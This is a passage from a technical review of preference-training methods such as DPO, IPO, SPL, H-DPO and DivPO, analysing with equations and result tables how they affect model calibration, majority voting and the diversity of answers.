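Weighting slows training on doubtful pairs, but it doesn't change the target for a single pair. Multiplying a loss by 0.1 leaves its minimum in the same place, which for DPO is an infinite margin. Softening the label does move the minimum. If the label says that the chosen answer is better with probability 1 − ε, the loss becomes

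−(1 − ε) · log σ(τh) − ε · log σ(−τh)

The loss with softened labels is lowest when σ(τh) = 1 − ε, where h is the margin and 1 − ε is the softened label. For a 55% preference, this means τh = 0.2, or a margin of 2 at τ = 0.1. Softening every label to 90% gives τh = 2.2, or a margin of 22 at the same τ. That margin is finite but still large enough to make almost any answer look certain, so softening limits confidence only if the label is realistic and τ is suitable.

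Robust DPO (rDPO), which Afzali and colleagues also use, handles noisy labels in nearly the opposite way. It assumes that a share ε of the labels are accidentally reversed and corrects for them:

[−(1 − ε) · log σ(τh) + ε · log σ(−τh)] / (1 − 2ε)

The second term has the opposite sign. With ε = 0.1, the push towards a larger τh is always 0.125 stronger than DPO's, so it never fades to zero. This makes sense if the aim is to recover a clear preference hidden by labelling mistakes, but if people really are divided, it makes the model more certain when it should be less certain.

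Xiao and colleagues applied label smoothing to the correct answers in exam questions after alignment, not to preference labels. It lowered ECE on all four models, but for Llama only from 0.195 to 0.190. These results don't show what softening preference labels would do, and a literature search found no ECE measurements for it.

### Adjusting temperature after training

Temperature scaling divides the model's logits by a number T, chosen using a set of questions with known answers. A T above 1 lowers confidence without changing the order of the options, so the top answer and accuracy stay the same.

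In the ideal case above, a single temperature T would fully restore calibration. If DPO has raised calibrated probabilities to the power 1 + 1/τ, setting T to 1 + 1/τ reverses the change, so at τ = 0.05 the right temperature is 21. In a real model, margins grow by different amounts on different questions, so one temperature can't restore them all.

Jin and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked well when the questions used to choose T resembled the test questions, with an ECE of 0.022 to 0.059 across the four models. The table shows the results when each method was fitted only on Alpaca, a public set of general instructions, and then tested on the exam questions. It also includes their own method, CALM, which fine-tunes the model while learning a separate temperature and shift for each vocabulary token, chosen to increase entropy.

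| Model | ECE, no adjustment | Temperature scaling | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 |

Temperature scaling made two of the models worse. CALM lowered ECE in all four, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. The results for Llama and Mistral also varied noticeably between training runs.

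Even a well-chosen temperature can't separate reliable answers from unreliable ones once the model gives both the same confidence. If a model is 95% confident in its answers on two equally common subjects but is right 95% of the time on one and 45% on the other, lowering every confidence to 70% brings ECE to zero but doesn't show a user which answers to check. A single temperature also can't correct a model that is overconfident in some answers and underconfident in others, as after DPO on TriviaQA.

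Using temperature to rescale the probability of an answer letter the model has already chosen changes only the reported confidence, but raising the sampling temperature while the model writes a longer answer changes the words it picks and can introduce mistakes.

### What IPO's finite margin would lead one to expect

The literature search found no ECE measurement for an IPO-trained model, but the effect of IPO's target can be calculated for a simple case. Suppose the target applied directly to the answer letters in an exam question, and a calibrated model put 60% on its top answer. At τ = 1, the target margin is 0.5 and would raise confidence to 71%. At τ = 0.1, the margin is 5 and would raise it to 99.6%. This suggests that IPO would limit overconfidence under strong regularisation but help little at common settings.

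This is a prediction from the loss, not evidence about trained models. IPO sets a margin between the answers in its training pairs, but the margin between answer letters on a new question may differ. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that the result also depends on the reference model. If the reference model gives its top answers 90% probability when they are right only 60% of the time, IPO at τ = 1 would raise that probability to 94%. In practice, DPO's margins are also finite because training stops.

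In the closest experiment, Huang and colleagues capped DPO's margin by replacing τh in the loss with the smaller of τh and a limit between 1.4 and 3.8. The limit is lower when the reference model is less certain. Above it, the loss no longer increases the margin, whereas IPO's loss would reduce it. IPO's target for τh is also much lower, at 0.5. They trained Mistral-7B for ten epochs with each loss and tested it on the factual questions.

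| Epochs | DPO, accuracy | DPO, ECE | With ceiling, accuracy | With ceiling, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 0.282 | 47.6% | 0.279 |
| 5 | 45.8% | 0.354 | 47.5% | 0.298 |
| 10 | 42.9% | 0.410 | 47.6% | 0.363 |

The ceiling slowed the rise in ECE but didn't prevent it. After ten epochs, average confidence was 83.9% with both losses. If the models were overconfident at every level of confidence, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so the ceiling's lower ECE at that point would come entirely from preserving accuracy. The ceiling did reduce the number of wrong answers at 95% confidence or more, to 1,480 from 2,137 under DPO. IPO's lower target might restrain average confidence better, but it could also fail to, because IPO, like the ceiling, limits the margin between recorded answers and not the model's confidence in an answer to a new question.

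## What preference training does to self-consistency and majority voting

Self-consistency relies on differences between samples, both to improve on a single answer and to show how confident the model is. If preference training makes the samples more alike, each extra sample adds less to the vote, and strong agreement may no longer mean the answer is right.

### When a vote beats a single answer

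With unlimited samples, a vote returns the answer the model gives most often, as Liu, Qu and colleagues point out in *PETS* (2026). Voting over many samples therefore helps on a question only if the most frequent answer is right. The samples must also differ, because sixteen identical answers give the same result as one.

Suppose a model gives three answers to a question, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. Raising each probability to the power 10 and rescaling them to add up to one sharpens the distribution to 78.6%, 20.7% and 0.7%. The chance that two samples agree rises from 34.5% to 66%. The table shows how often one sample, a vote of five and an unlimited vote give the right answer, with ties broken at random.

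| | Before sharpening | After sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| First answer is right: one sample | 40% | 79% |
| First answer is right: vote of 5 | 44% | 93% |
| First answer is right: unlimited vote | 100% | 100% |
| Second answer is right: one sample | 35% | 21% |
| Second answer is right: vote of 5 | 35% | 7% |
| Second answer is right: unlimited vote | 0% | 0% |

If the first answer is right, sharpening nearly doubles the accuracy of a single sample, so the gain from voting over unlimited samples falls from 60 percentage points to 21. But voting over five samples adds 15 points after sharpening, compared with 4 before, because a small vote is more likely to identify the most frequent answer.

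If the second answer is right, the same change lowers single-sample accuracy from 35% to 21%. Agreement still rises, so anyone who judged the model by agreement would think it had improved.

This example illustrates sharpening but does not model DPO. Raising shares to a power never changes the order of the answers, whereas DPO can reorder them. At τ = 1, a 60:40 preference for the second answer, which is correct, over the first changes the ratio of second to first from 35:40 to 52.5:40 and so puts the correct answer ahead. Preference training can therefore make majority voting more or less accurate, depending on which answers are preferred in the data.

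### Olmo 3 before and after DPO

In the Olmo 3 study, Karouzos and colleagues compared single answers with majority votes over 16 answers. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy from 56.0% to 80.4%, but raised the final Think model's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Even with voting, the base model was less accurate than a single answer from Think.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's small gain to the similarity of its correct solutions. But the vote counts only final answers, so 15 correct solutions get the same 15 votes whether or not they use the same method. Think also had little room to improve, because every model's pass@16 on GSM8K was between 94% and 97%. Even choosing a correct sample whenever there was one would have added at most 4 points to Think's score.

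Comparing models of equal accuracy avoids this ceiling. On algebra problems, a model trained only with reinforcement learning and the Think model without its reasoning both scored about 49%. The reinforcement learning model had twice as much semantic diversity among its correct answers and gained 15 points from voting, while the Think model gained 7. Here too, the difference in gains must come from the final answers. Voting helps when a model's errors are scattered across samples, but not when it always fails on the same half of the problems.

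All these figures describe whole training pipelines. To see what happened at the DPO stage, we can compare the checkpoints immediately before and after it:

| Task and model line | One answer, before DPO | One answer, after DPO | Vote of 16, before DPO | Vote of 16, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Instruct | 73% | 77% | 84.4% | 86.4% |
| GSM8K, Think | 92% | 85% | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Geometry, Think | 50% | 50% | 54.7% | 54.5% |
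| CRUXEval, Instruct | 32.4% | 32.9% | 43.5% | 40.0% |
| CRUXEval, Think | 19.2% | 17.4% | 28.2% | 26.5% |
| TruthfulQA, Instruct | 9.4% | 8.2% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| TruthfulQA, Think | 9.7% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 6.6% |

DPO had no consistent effect on the gain from voting. In the Instruct line, the gain shrank from about 11 points to 9 on GSM8K and from 11 to 7 on CRUXEval. In the Think line, it grew from about 1 point to 4 on GSM8K, because single answers lost more accuracy than the vote did. The gain fell from 24 points in the base model to 0.4 in Think, but most of that drop happened during supervised training, before DPO. The comparison can't separate the effect of the DPO loss from that of the preference data used with it.

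TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and voting lowered accuracy on it for every model. Karouzos and colleagues explain that the models converge on the misconception. They also argue that lost diversity makes the error worse, but their figures don't support this. Voting lowered accuracy by 1.4 points for the base model, 1.7 for the final Think model and only 0.1 for the final Instruct model. The largest drop, 4 points, was in an RL-Zero model that had kept nearly all of the base model's diversity on this task. In the three-answer example, sharpening also reduces the accuracy lost by voting over unlimited samples, from 35 points to 21, because single samples are already wrong more often.

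Pass@16 counts a question as solved if at least one of 16 samples is correct, so sharpening hurts it most when the right answer is rare. If the third answer in the example is right, pass@16 falls from 99% to 11%. On TruthfulQA, DPO lowered pass@16 from 24.0% to 20.8% in the Instruct line and from 21.5% to 13.8% in the Think line. But on CRUXEval, DPO raised Instruct's pass@16 from 73.6% to 84.5%, even though semantic diversity fell by more than two thirds.

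On HumanEval, the final Think model solved more problems than the final Instruct model with one attempt (87.7% against 81.2%), but Instruct solved more with 16 attempts (98.2% against 95.7%). Think's programs were slightly more varied than Instruct's on the embedding measure (0.117 against 0.093), which casts doubt on Karouzos and colleagues' suggestion that Think's extra samples repeat the same solutions. The gap at 16 attempts is also only four problems out of 164. Instruct was already ahead at 16 attempts before DPO, which raised Instruct's score by about one problem and lowered Think's by about one.

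### Voting on questions that a model usually gets wrong

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested voting on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The study drew 64 samples per question from each of two small instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

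Both results are possible because a large vote pushes accuracy on each question towards 0% or 100%. Qwen's most frequent answer was wrong on about 63% of the questions. If a single sample is sometimes right on one of these questions, voting lowers accuracy, even if only by a point or two. Where the most frequent answer is right, voting can raise accuracy by much more, up to 66 points for Qwen. The high share of questions where voting does harm therefore mainly reflects how hard the questions are, and voting still slightly raises average accuracy across the set.

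The problem is knowing when to trust the vote. If agreement were a good guide, accuracy would rise steadily with the share of samples that support the winning answer. The table shows how often the winning answer was right:

| Share of samples that agree | Qwen, winning answer right | Llama, winning answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 25–50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50–75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75–100% | 52.5% | 28.6% |

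Qwen's answers were somewhat more likely to be correct when agreement was strong, but almost half of those answers were still wrong. Strong agreement did not make Llama's answers any more likely to be correct. Llama's accuracy appears to fall at high agreement, but this could be chance because the highest-agreement group contains only 35 questions.

Bahuguna also tried a rule that draws eight samples, accepts their majority answer if at least 75% agree, and otherwise votes over 64 samples. Its accuracy was within 0.2 points of 64-sample voting every time, and it needed 63% to 71% as many samples. Checking for agreement therefore saved computation but did not identify the questions on which voting was harmful.

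Token probabilities were no better at settling disagreements between samples. In a second run with Qwen, Bahuguna looked at samples whose answer differed from the most frequent one. On 69 questions held back for this test, the model typically assigned the letter it gave a probability hundreds of millions of times that of the next option. Bahuguna infers that the model has already settled on an answer during its reasoning, so the final token only repeats it. Among samples for the same question, correct answers were no more likely than wrong ones to have a very large probability gap. There is therefore little reason to expect that weighting votes by the answer token's probability would help, although Bahuguna did not test this.

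The results show that agreement can be misleading in tuned models. However, Bahuguna did not compare these models with earlier checkpoints, so the study cannot show whether preference training caused the problem or whether it already existed.

### Agreement before and after DPO

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) compares training stages of Zephyr, a model built on Mistral-7B. For each TruthfulQA question, Liu drew ten samples and grouped them by how many two-word sequences they shared. All ten samples fell into a single group on 0% of questions for the base model, 1.5% after supervised training and 4.0% after DPO.

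Liu concludes that DPO, rather than supervised training, causes the loss of variety. The figures fit this conclusion, but the effect is small. If the test used 200 questions, as several of the paper's experiments did, the rise from 1.5% to 4.0% amounts to five questions. For Tulu 3, which went through DPO and then reinforcement learning, the share was only 0.5%. The effect is much larger across a whole post-training pipeline. For Qwen3-14B, the share rose from 1.0% in the base model to 28.5% in the instruction-tuned one.

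How much a model's answers appear to agree also depends heavily on how they are grouped. In Liu's main experiment, all the answers to a question fell into one group for 40% of questions when grouped by shared word sequences, but for 79% when grouped by embeddings. Raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 lowered the 40% figure only to 38%, so more random sampling did little to restore disagreement.

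When a model's sampled answers agree completely both on questions it gets right and on questions it gets wrong, agreement cannot distinguish between those questions, so its AUROC on them is 0.5 by definition. Token entropy can still vary between these questions, and Liu found that it had an AUROC of 0.603, slightly better than chance. But DPO also reduces the range of token entropy. Average token entropy was 1.175 in the base model, 1.055 after supervised training and 0.776 after DPO, so the DPO stage accounted for 70% of the total fall.

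### Training on the majority answer

Some developers use agreement to create the preference data. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, introduced a method of this kind, ScPO, for problems without known answers. Each round has four steps:

1. The model generates eight solutions to each problem, and the method counts their final answers.
2. A solution with the most frequent answer becomes the chosen one, and a solution with the least frequent answer becomes the rejected one.
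3. The method discards problems on which no answer has at least half the votes. The second round raises this threshold to 60% or 70%.
4. The model trains on the remaining pairs with the DPO loss plus a supervised loss on the chosen solution. Both have a weight equal to the difference in votes divided by eight.

Prasad and colleagues applied the method to Llama-3-8B for two rounds. They compared it with training on pairs in which the chosen answer was known to be correct, again with the DPO loss and a supervised term. The results give direct measurements of voting before and after preference training:

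| | GSM8K, one answer | GSM8K, vote of 8 | MATH, one answer | MATH, vote of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.2% | 51.8% | 14.5% | 18.2% |
| Majority labels, round 1 | 61.0% | 71.5% | 17.4% | 25.7% |
| Majority labels, round 2 | 63.9% | 71.1% | 19.7% | 24.6% |
| Known answers, round 1 | 61.4% | 72.9% | 18.6% | 26.9% |
| Known answers, round 2 | 64.3% | 72.6% | 20.3% | 26.9% |

Training with majority-vote labels worked almost as well as training with known answers. The first round of training improved the accuracy of both single answers and majority votes. In the second round, single answers kept improving, but majority-vote accuracy stayed flat or fell slightly, which Prasad and colleagues attribute to the model's greater consistency.

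The second round reduced voting accuracy much more when the labels came from a reward model. On GSM8K, single-answer accuracy rose from 48.7% to 50.1%, but voting accuracy fell from 70.0% to 61.3%, a drop that testing only single answers would have missed. The preference loss may not be the cause, since supervised training on majority answers produced a milder version of the same pattern. In the second round of that training, single-answer accuracy rose from 53.5% to 56.7% while voting accuracy fell from 63.9% to 62.6%.

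The method depends on the majority being right more often than the minority. On MATH, when at least half the samples had to agree, chosen answers were correct 57 percentage points more often than rejected ones. With a threshold of 10%, the difference was 18 points. A threshold of 70% raised the difference to 68 points but left fewer than 700 training pairs, and the trained model scored 14.8%, barely above its starting accuracy.

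With eight samples, an answer can also reach a threshold of half the votes even if the model gives that answer less than half the time. In the example with shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, one of the answers receives at least four of the eight votes about 78% of the time. If the answer with the 35% share is right, most of the preference pairs from such a question favour a wrong answer.

The winning answer's share of the votes rose with each round of training on every dataset. Prasad and colleagues suggest three reasons: the model becomes more accurate, preference training reduces diversity, and the model learns to give its former majority answer in a single attempt. Higher agreement indicates better answers only in the first case. If training turns a 60% majority into a 90% majority on every question, agreement rises just as much on questions where the majority is wrong.

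The reported correlation between vote share and accuracy on the test sets is 0.8, so vote share was informative on these tasks. But a high correlation doesn't show that vote share is calibrated, so a developer who wants to use it as a confidence measure after preference training would need to check it on new questions with known answers.

Known answers also help during training. When Prasad and colleagues combined them with majority labels on additional problems, accuracy on GSM8K after two rounds was 66.6% for single answers and 74.8% for majority voting. This was the only one of their main methods whose majority-vote accuracy improved in the second round, though only by half a percentage point.

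These experiments used DPO, so IPO's effect on voting can only be calculated for now. Prasad and colleagues set τ to 0.5, which gives IPO a target margin of 1. But ScPO uses the latest model as the reference in each round, so the changes would add up, as in the repeated rounds Chen and colleagues analysed. IPO could therefore slow the growth of agreement over a few rounds, but would not stop it if the rounds continued.

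## Whether changed objectives keep diversity without losing quality

Researchers have tried to keep answers varied by changing either the penalty that ties a model to its reference model or the preference pairs it learns from. Raising the sampling temperature also adds variety and requires no training, so a changed objective is useful only if it gives more varied answers than ordinary DPO at the same quality.

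### Other divergences

The DPO loss contains log t for each answer, where t is the answer's probability divided by its reference probability. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, trace this logarithm to the reverse KL penalty. If the penalty uses another divergence, a different function g takes the logarithm's place:

loss = −log σ(τ · g(t_chosen) − τ · g(t_rejected))

The table gives g for four divergences and the probability that answer B keeps at the optimum when most people prefer A, the reference gives each answer 50%, and τ is 0.1. The α-divergence lies between reverse and forward KL, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. The percentages follow from the formulas and are not experimental results.

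| Penalty | g(t), up to a constant | 60% prefer A | 80% prefer A | 99% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | log t | 1.7% | 0.0001% | practically 0 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | −2/√t | 6.6% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| Forward KL | −1/t | 10.8% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Jensen-Shannon | log(t/(1 + t)) | 0.6% | 0.00003% | practically 0 |

As the reward gap grows, B's probability shrinks exponentially under reverse KL but only roughly in inverse proportion to the gap under forward KL. Jensen-Shannon appears to reduce B's probability more than reverse KL here only because, at the same τ, its penalty is about half as strong near the reference. At τ = 0.2, it leaves B with 4.7% in the first case and 0.03% in the second.

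The substitution works only if the penalty becomes infinitely steep as t approaches zero, so that every answer keeps some probability. Two other common divergences, total variation and chi-squared, don't meet this condition. They can reduce an answer's probability to zero, and the trained policy then no longer determines that answer's reward.

Like reverse KL, the other three divergences preserve the reference model's probability ratio between answers with equal rewards, because g(t) must be the same for all of those answers. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the choice of divergence therefore changes how much probability wrong answers keep, but not how evenly the model uses the correct ones. The choice matters more on questions of taste, where good answers differ slightly in reward.

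Changing the divergence doesn't solve the problem of single labels either, because the loss, unlike IPO's, still has no finite target. Forward KL does slow the fall of the rejected answer's probability towards zero. If the chosen answer stays at its reference probability and τ is 0.1, the loss under forward KL reaches 0.01 when the rejected answer still has 2.1% of its reference probability. Under reverse KL, the same loss requires a log-ratio margin of 46, which leaves the rejected answer with almost none of its reference probability.

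According to *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the experiments by Wang and colleagues showed that reverse KL gave the best accuracy but the least diversity, while forward KL gave the most diversity but somewhat lower accuracy. Wang and colleagues also prove that if the divergence between two models is small, their expected calibration error (ECE) must be similar. A model that stays close to the reference model therefore keeps roughly the same calibration, whether good or bad.

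### Separate weights for entropy and for the reference

The KL penalty does two jobs, which become visible when it is written out:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = entropy of π + average of log π_ref(y) over answers drawn from π

The first term rewards variety, and the second rewards answers that are likely under the reference model. DPO weights both terms by τ. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives them separate weights in a method called Soft Preference Learning (SPL). *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (Omura, Fujita and Kataoka, 2025) does the same in H-DPO, where H stands for entropy.

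Let τ_H be the weight on entropy and τ_R the weight on the reference. The quantity to maximise is the average, over answers drawn from π, of

r(y) + τ_R · log π_ref(y) − τ_H · log π(y)

Dividing by τ_H and collecting the terms that don't contain π, as in the derivation for RLHF, gives the optimum

π_opt(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(τ_R/τ_H) · exp(r(y)/τ_H)

The matching loss for preference pairs is DPO's with two weights:

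−log σ(τ_H · log(π(chosen)/π(rejected)) − τ_R · log(π_ref(chosen)/π_ref(rejected)))

Raising τ_H above τ_R weakens the influence of both the reference and the rewards, which spreads probability out. Lowering it below τ_R has the opposite effect and sharpens the policy. The next table uses the cat names again, with a reward of 1 for Ash and 0 for the others. τ_R is 0.25 in the first four columns.

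| | τ_H = 0.2 | τ_H = 0.25 (DPO) | τ_H = 0.5 | τ_H = 1 | DPO, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 99.1% | 97.3% | 78.1% | 52.3% | 64.4% |
| Smoke | 0.5% | 1.3% | 9.2% | 17.9% | 17.8% |
| Misty | 0.3% | 0.9% | 7.5% | 16.2% | 11.9% |
| Pebble | 0.1% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 13.6% | 5.9% |
| Effective number of answers | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 2.7 |

The rewards have the same effect in the last two columns, which differ only in how much of the reference's own ranking is kept. If the reference gave all four names equal probability, the two columns would be identical. Separate weights therefore have an advantage over a larger τ when the reference already has strong favourites. In the earlier example, the reference answers A 90% of the time although 60% of people prefer B. DPO at τ = 1 still answers A 86% of the time, but setting τ_H = 1 and τ_R = 0.1 lowers this to 45%, close to the 40% that preference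 matching would require.

Giving the reference model less weight also weakens its protection against nonsense. With separate weights, the optimum is DPO's optimum at τ = τ_R with every answer's probability raised to the power τ_R/τ_H and rescaled, so Slocum and colleagues call τ_H/τ_R a global temperature. Ordinary temperature rescales the probabilities in the same way, but one token at a time. Slocum and colleagues regard the global version as safer because it preserves the ranking of whole answers by probability.

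Even with that order, nonsensical answers can together be more likely than sensible ones. Suppose a DPO model gives one sensible answer 99% of the time and otherwise begins with a garbled token, followed by any of 10,000 equally likely endings. At a global temperature of 2, the garbled answers together have 91% of the probability, although each is still far less likely than the sensible one. At an ordinary temperature of 2, they have 9%. The formula therefore can't explain why SPL's text stayed readable in the experiments. A more likely reason is that training starts from a fluent model and compares only recorded answers, so it ends far from the optimum.

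### What the separate weights did in practice

To spread probability with their method, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on Anthropic's dialogues with τ_R = 0.1 and τ_H from 0.1 to 1.1. They compared the results with those of a DPO model sampled at temperatures from 1 to 1.5. They also sampled from the DPO model at higher temperatures using min-p, top-p and top-k, three rules that exclude improbable tokens.

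The paper plots quality against diversity in nine comparisons, pairing each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures. The quality measures were a chatbot benchmark, a reward model's score, and the answers' probability under the reference model. SPL had a better trade-off than DPO with plain temperature in all nine comparisons. It beat all the sampling rules in only six, so in the other three a developer could have done about as well without retraining. In short stories about a doctor, the DPO model often reused the same name. At a temperature of 1.4, it varied the names more but also produced words that don't exist.

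In mathematics, SPL helped only on hard problems, and standard DPO did best on easy and medium ones. With 128 attempts per problem, SPL solved 10% more of the hard GSM8K problems than DPO at temperature 1, and 4% more than DPO at a higher temperature. The hard subset has 200 problems, so 4% is at most eight problems. SPL needed 84 attempts to match standard DPO with 128.

With the same training recipe, the DPO model had a higher ECE on MMLU and TruthfulQA than the supervised model it started from. Increasing τ_H soon brought ECE below that starting level, with similar accuracy. However, answers on these tests are single letters, and global and ordinary temperature are the same for one-token answers. So at the ideal optimum, temperature scaling after DPO would give the same calibration without retraining.

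Omura and colleagues mostly tried to make models sharper rather than more diverse. They argue that reverse KL can fail to concentrate enough on one peak, and that engineers already sharpen models by sampling at temperatures below 1. They trained a Mistral-based model on UltraFeedback with τ_R = 0.01 and three random seeds. The table also includes a DPO run with a smaller τ.

| | Entropy per token | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
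|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ_H/τ_R = 0.8 | 0.98 | 28.7% | 27.8% | 31.9% | 59.9% |
| τ_H/τ_R = 0.9 | 1.11 | 28.8% | 29.6% | 32.3% | 60.9% |
| τ_H/τ_R = 0.95 | 1.22 | 27.8% | 30.7% | 32.4% | 60.2% |
| DPO, τ = 0.01 | 1.32 | 26.4% | 28.8% | 31.8% | 59.6% |
| DPO, τ = 0.009 | not given | 25.1% | 26.4% | 31.9% | 59.5% |

Mild sharpening raised all four scores, though the GSM8K gain of 2.4 points is about the size of the reported error. A ratio of 1.2 raised entropy to 1.72. Entropy was measured on samples at temperature 1 but accuracy at or near temperature 0, so the table doesn't show how good the more varied samples were.

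The last row, DPO at τ = 0.009, is a useful control because its τ_H, and therefore the exponent of the rewards, is the same as in the run with a ratio of 0.9. If H-DPO's advantage is real, it comes from giving more weight to answers that were already likely under the reference model. The improvement didn't fully carry over to Llama-3.2-1B, where sharpening lowered the HumanEval score from 2.7% to below 1%.

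Omura and colleagues also claim more diversity at equal performance. Their sharpened models lost less accuracy on MMLU-Pro as the sampling temperature rose, so their samples had higher entropy at the same score. A developer could sharpen the model in training and then raise the temperature to recover variety, which is the opposite of what Slocum and colleagues recommend. The two groups used different tests and values of τ_R that differed by a factor of ten, so their results don't show which approach is better.

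At τ_R = 0.01, all of H-DPO's settings have nearly deterministic optima. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and one is preferred 51:49, the optimal model gives the preferred answer 99.3% of the time at a ratio of 0.8 and 96.6% at 1.2. The measured differences in entropy must therefore depend largely on how far training moved the models towards those optima.

### Choosing rare answers

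Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), introduced by Lanchantin and colleagues, keeps the DPO loss but changes how the preference pairs are selected. The model generates many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. A threshold ρ sets how close an answer's score must be to the best to count as good, or to the worst to count as bad. The chosen answer is the rarest good one, and the rejected answer is the most common bad one.

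Suppose the scores are 0.90 for Ash, 0.85 for Pebble, 0.20 for Dustbin and 0.15 for Sludge, and the model often suggests Ash and Dustbin. Pairing the best answer with the worst makes Ash the preferred answer and Sludge the rejected one. DivPO with ρ = 10% prefers Pebble and rejects Dustbin, so training no longer favors Ash, which was already common. Rarity can be measured by low probability under the model, unusual words, or a rating from another language model.

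The labels now favour rarity as well as quality, which changes the optimum even though the loss is the same. If the model keeps generating new answers during training, a good answer that becomes common stops being chosen, and probability moves back to the others. With a fixed dataset, the labels keep favouring answers that were once rare, even if they become common.

In the first test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was prompted to generate a fictional person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in a strict format. Every correctly formatted answer received the same reward. Diversity is the number of distinct values divided by the number of valid answers among 10,000 attempts, averaged over the three attributes. The DivPO rows use word frequency to measure rarity.

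| | Diversity | Reward-model score | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.1% | 0.141 | 45.5% |
| DPO, fixed data | 20.4% | 0.142 | 99.3% |
| DivPO, fixed data | 45.0% | 0.139 | 98.7% |
| DPO, fresh samples | 8.5% | 0.139 | 99.99% |
| DivPO, fresh samples | 54.1% | 0.141 | 99.8% |

When both methods trained on fresh samples, DivPO's answers were more than six times as diverse as DPO's, at about the same quality. The paper's abstract gives this gain as 45.6%, which is the difference in percentage points. DPO's pairs only contrasted valid answers with invalid ones, so no label favoured one name over another, yet DPO on fresh samples still narrowed the model's answers.

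With fixed data, DPO's apparent loss of diversity is partly an effect of the measure, which is the share of valid answers that are distinct. In 10,000 attempts, the untrained model produced about 1,100 distinct values per attribute, because more than half of its answers were invalid, and the DPO-trained model produced about 2,000. The share still fell after DPO because repeats accumulate as the number of valid answers grows.

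In the second test, the models had to list five words that could appear in a story with a given title. The next table shows the number of different words in 16 answers and the share of comparisons each model won against the untrained model, as judged by a reward model. DivPO here measures rarity by low probability.

| | Different words | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8 | |
| DPO | 31.1 | 83.5% |
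| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 34.3 | 84.1% |
| DivPO, ρ = 20% | 44.4 | 75.9% |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 54.3 | 67.7% |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 72.1 | 39.7% |

At a matched win rate, DivPO produces 10% more diversity than DPO in this task. Lanchantin and colleagues report a gain of 74.6% "while maintaining similar win rates", but that figure is for DivPO at ρ = 30%, where its win rate is 16 points lower than DPO's. When the untrained Llama turned these words into full stories, the stories based on DivPO's words at ρ = 10% contained 4% more distinct words than those based on DPO's, and their quality score was slightly lower.

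All the diversity measures in the story tests depend on wording. For the title "The Eyes of the World", the DivPO-trained model produced words such as "perspicacious" and "ennui". Such rare words make a list less predictable, but two stories can use different ones and still have the same plot.

### Letting answers tie

Developers usually discard pairs of similar quality, because DPO has to name a winner. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, a different group from the one that analysed repeated rounds, replace the Bradley-Terry model with two older models that allow a third outcome. In one of them, the Rao-Kupper model, the losses are

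clear preference: −log σ(τh − log 3)

tie: −log σ(τh − log 3) − log σ(−τh − log 3)

With the constant set to log 3, evenly matched answers tie half the time. The loss for a tie is lowest at h = 0, so tied answers keep the probability ratio they had under the reference model. Labeling two equally good answers as a tie prevents an accidental preference label from eliminating one of them, but it doesn't correct a ratio that was already uneven. When a pair has a clear preference and only one label, the loss still has no minimum at any finite h.

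Modelling ties can even make a policy concentrate more on one answer. Suppose 40% of raters choose A, 20% choose B and 40% call it a tie. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability and τ = 0.1, the optimal policy under ordinary DPO gives A a probability of 98.3% when ties are split at random and 99.9% when they are discarded. With the other model in the paper, due to Davidson, the probability is 99.97%. That model assigns a high probability to ties even between unequal answers, so the same votes imply a larger gap between A and B.

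Chen and colleagues tested both models on translation and on summaries of Reddit posts. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst translations formed the clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed the tie. Adding ties to the training data for ordinary DPO, with the slightly better answer marked as chosen, lowered performance in nearly every setting. The tie-aware versions performed about as well as DPO trained on clear pairs alone and stayed closer to the reference model in KL divergence.

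On new tied pairs at τ = 0.1, the scaled margin τh had a standard deviation of 13.2 under ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs, compared with 1.3 under the Rao-Kupper version and 2.0 under Davidson's. Ordinary DPO therefore strongly favoured one of two nearly equal translations, and tie-aware training largely removed this preference. The main experiments do not measure diversity among samples, so it is unclear whether users would see more varied translations.

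### Keeping several successful routes

Direct Diversity Optimization (DDO), which Ko and colleagues developed for agents that act in several steps, gives the model an explicit target for how to divide probability among successful actions. It returns to a point partway through a successful attempt, tries other actions from there and records which ones lead to success. The target for each successful action is its probability under the reference model, raised to a power (0.5 by default) and rescaled. If the reference model takes one successful action 90% of the time and another 10%, the target is 75:25.

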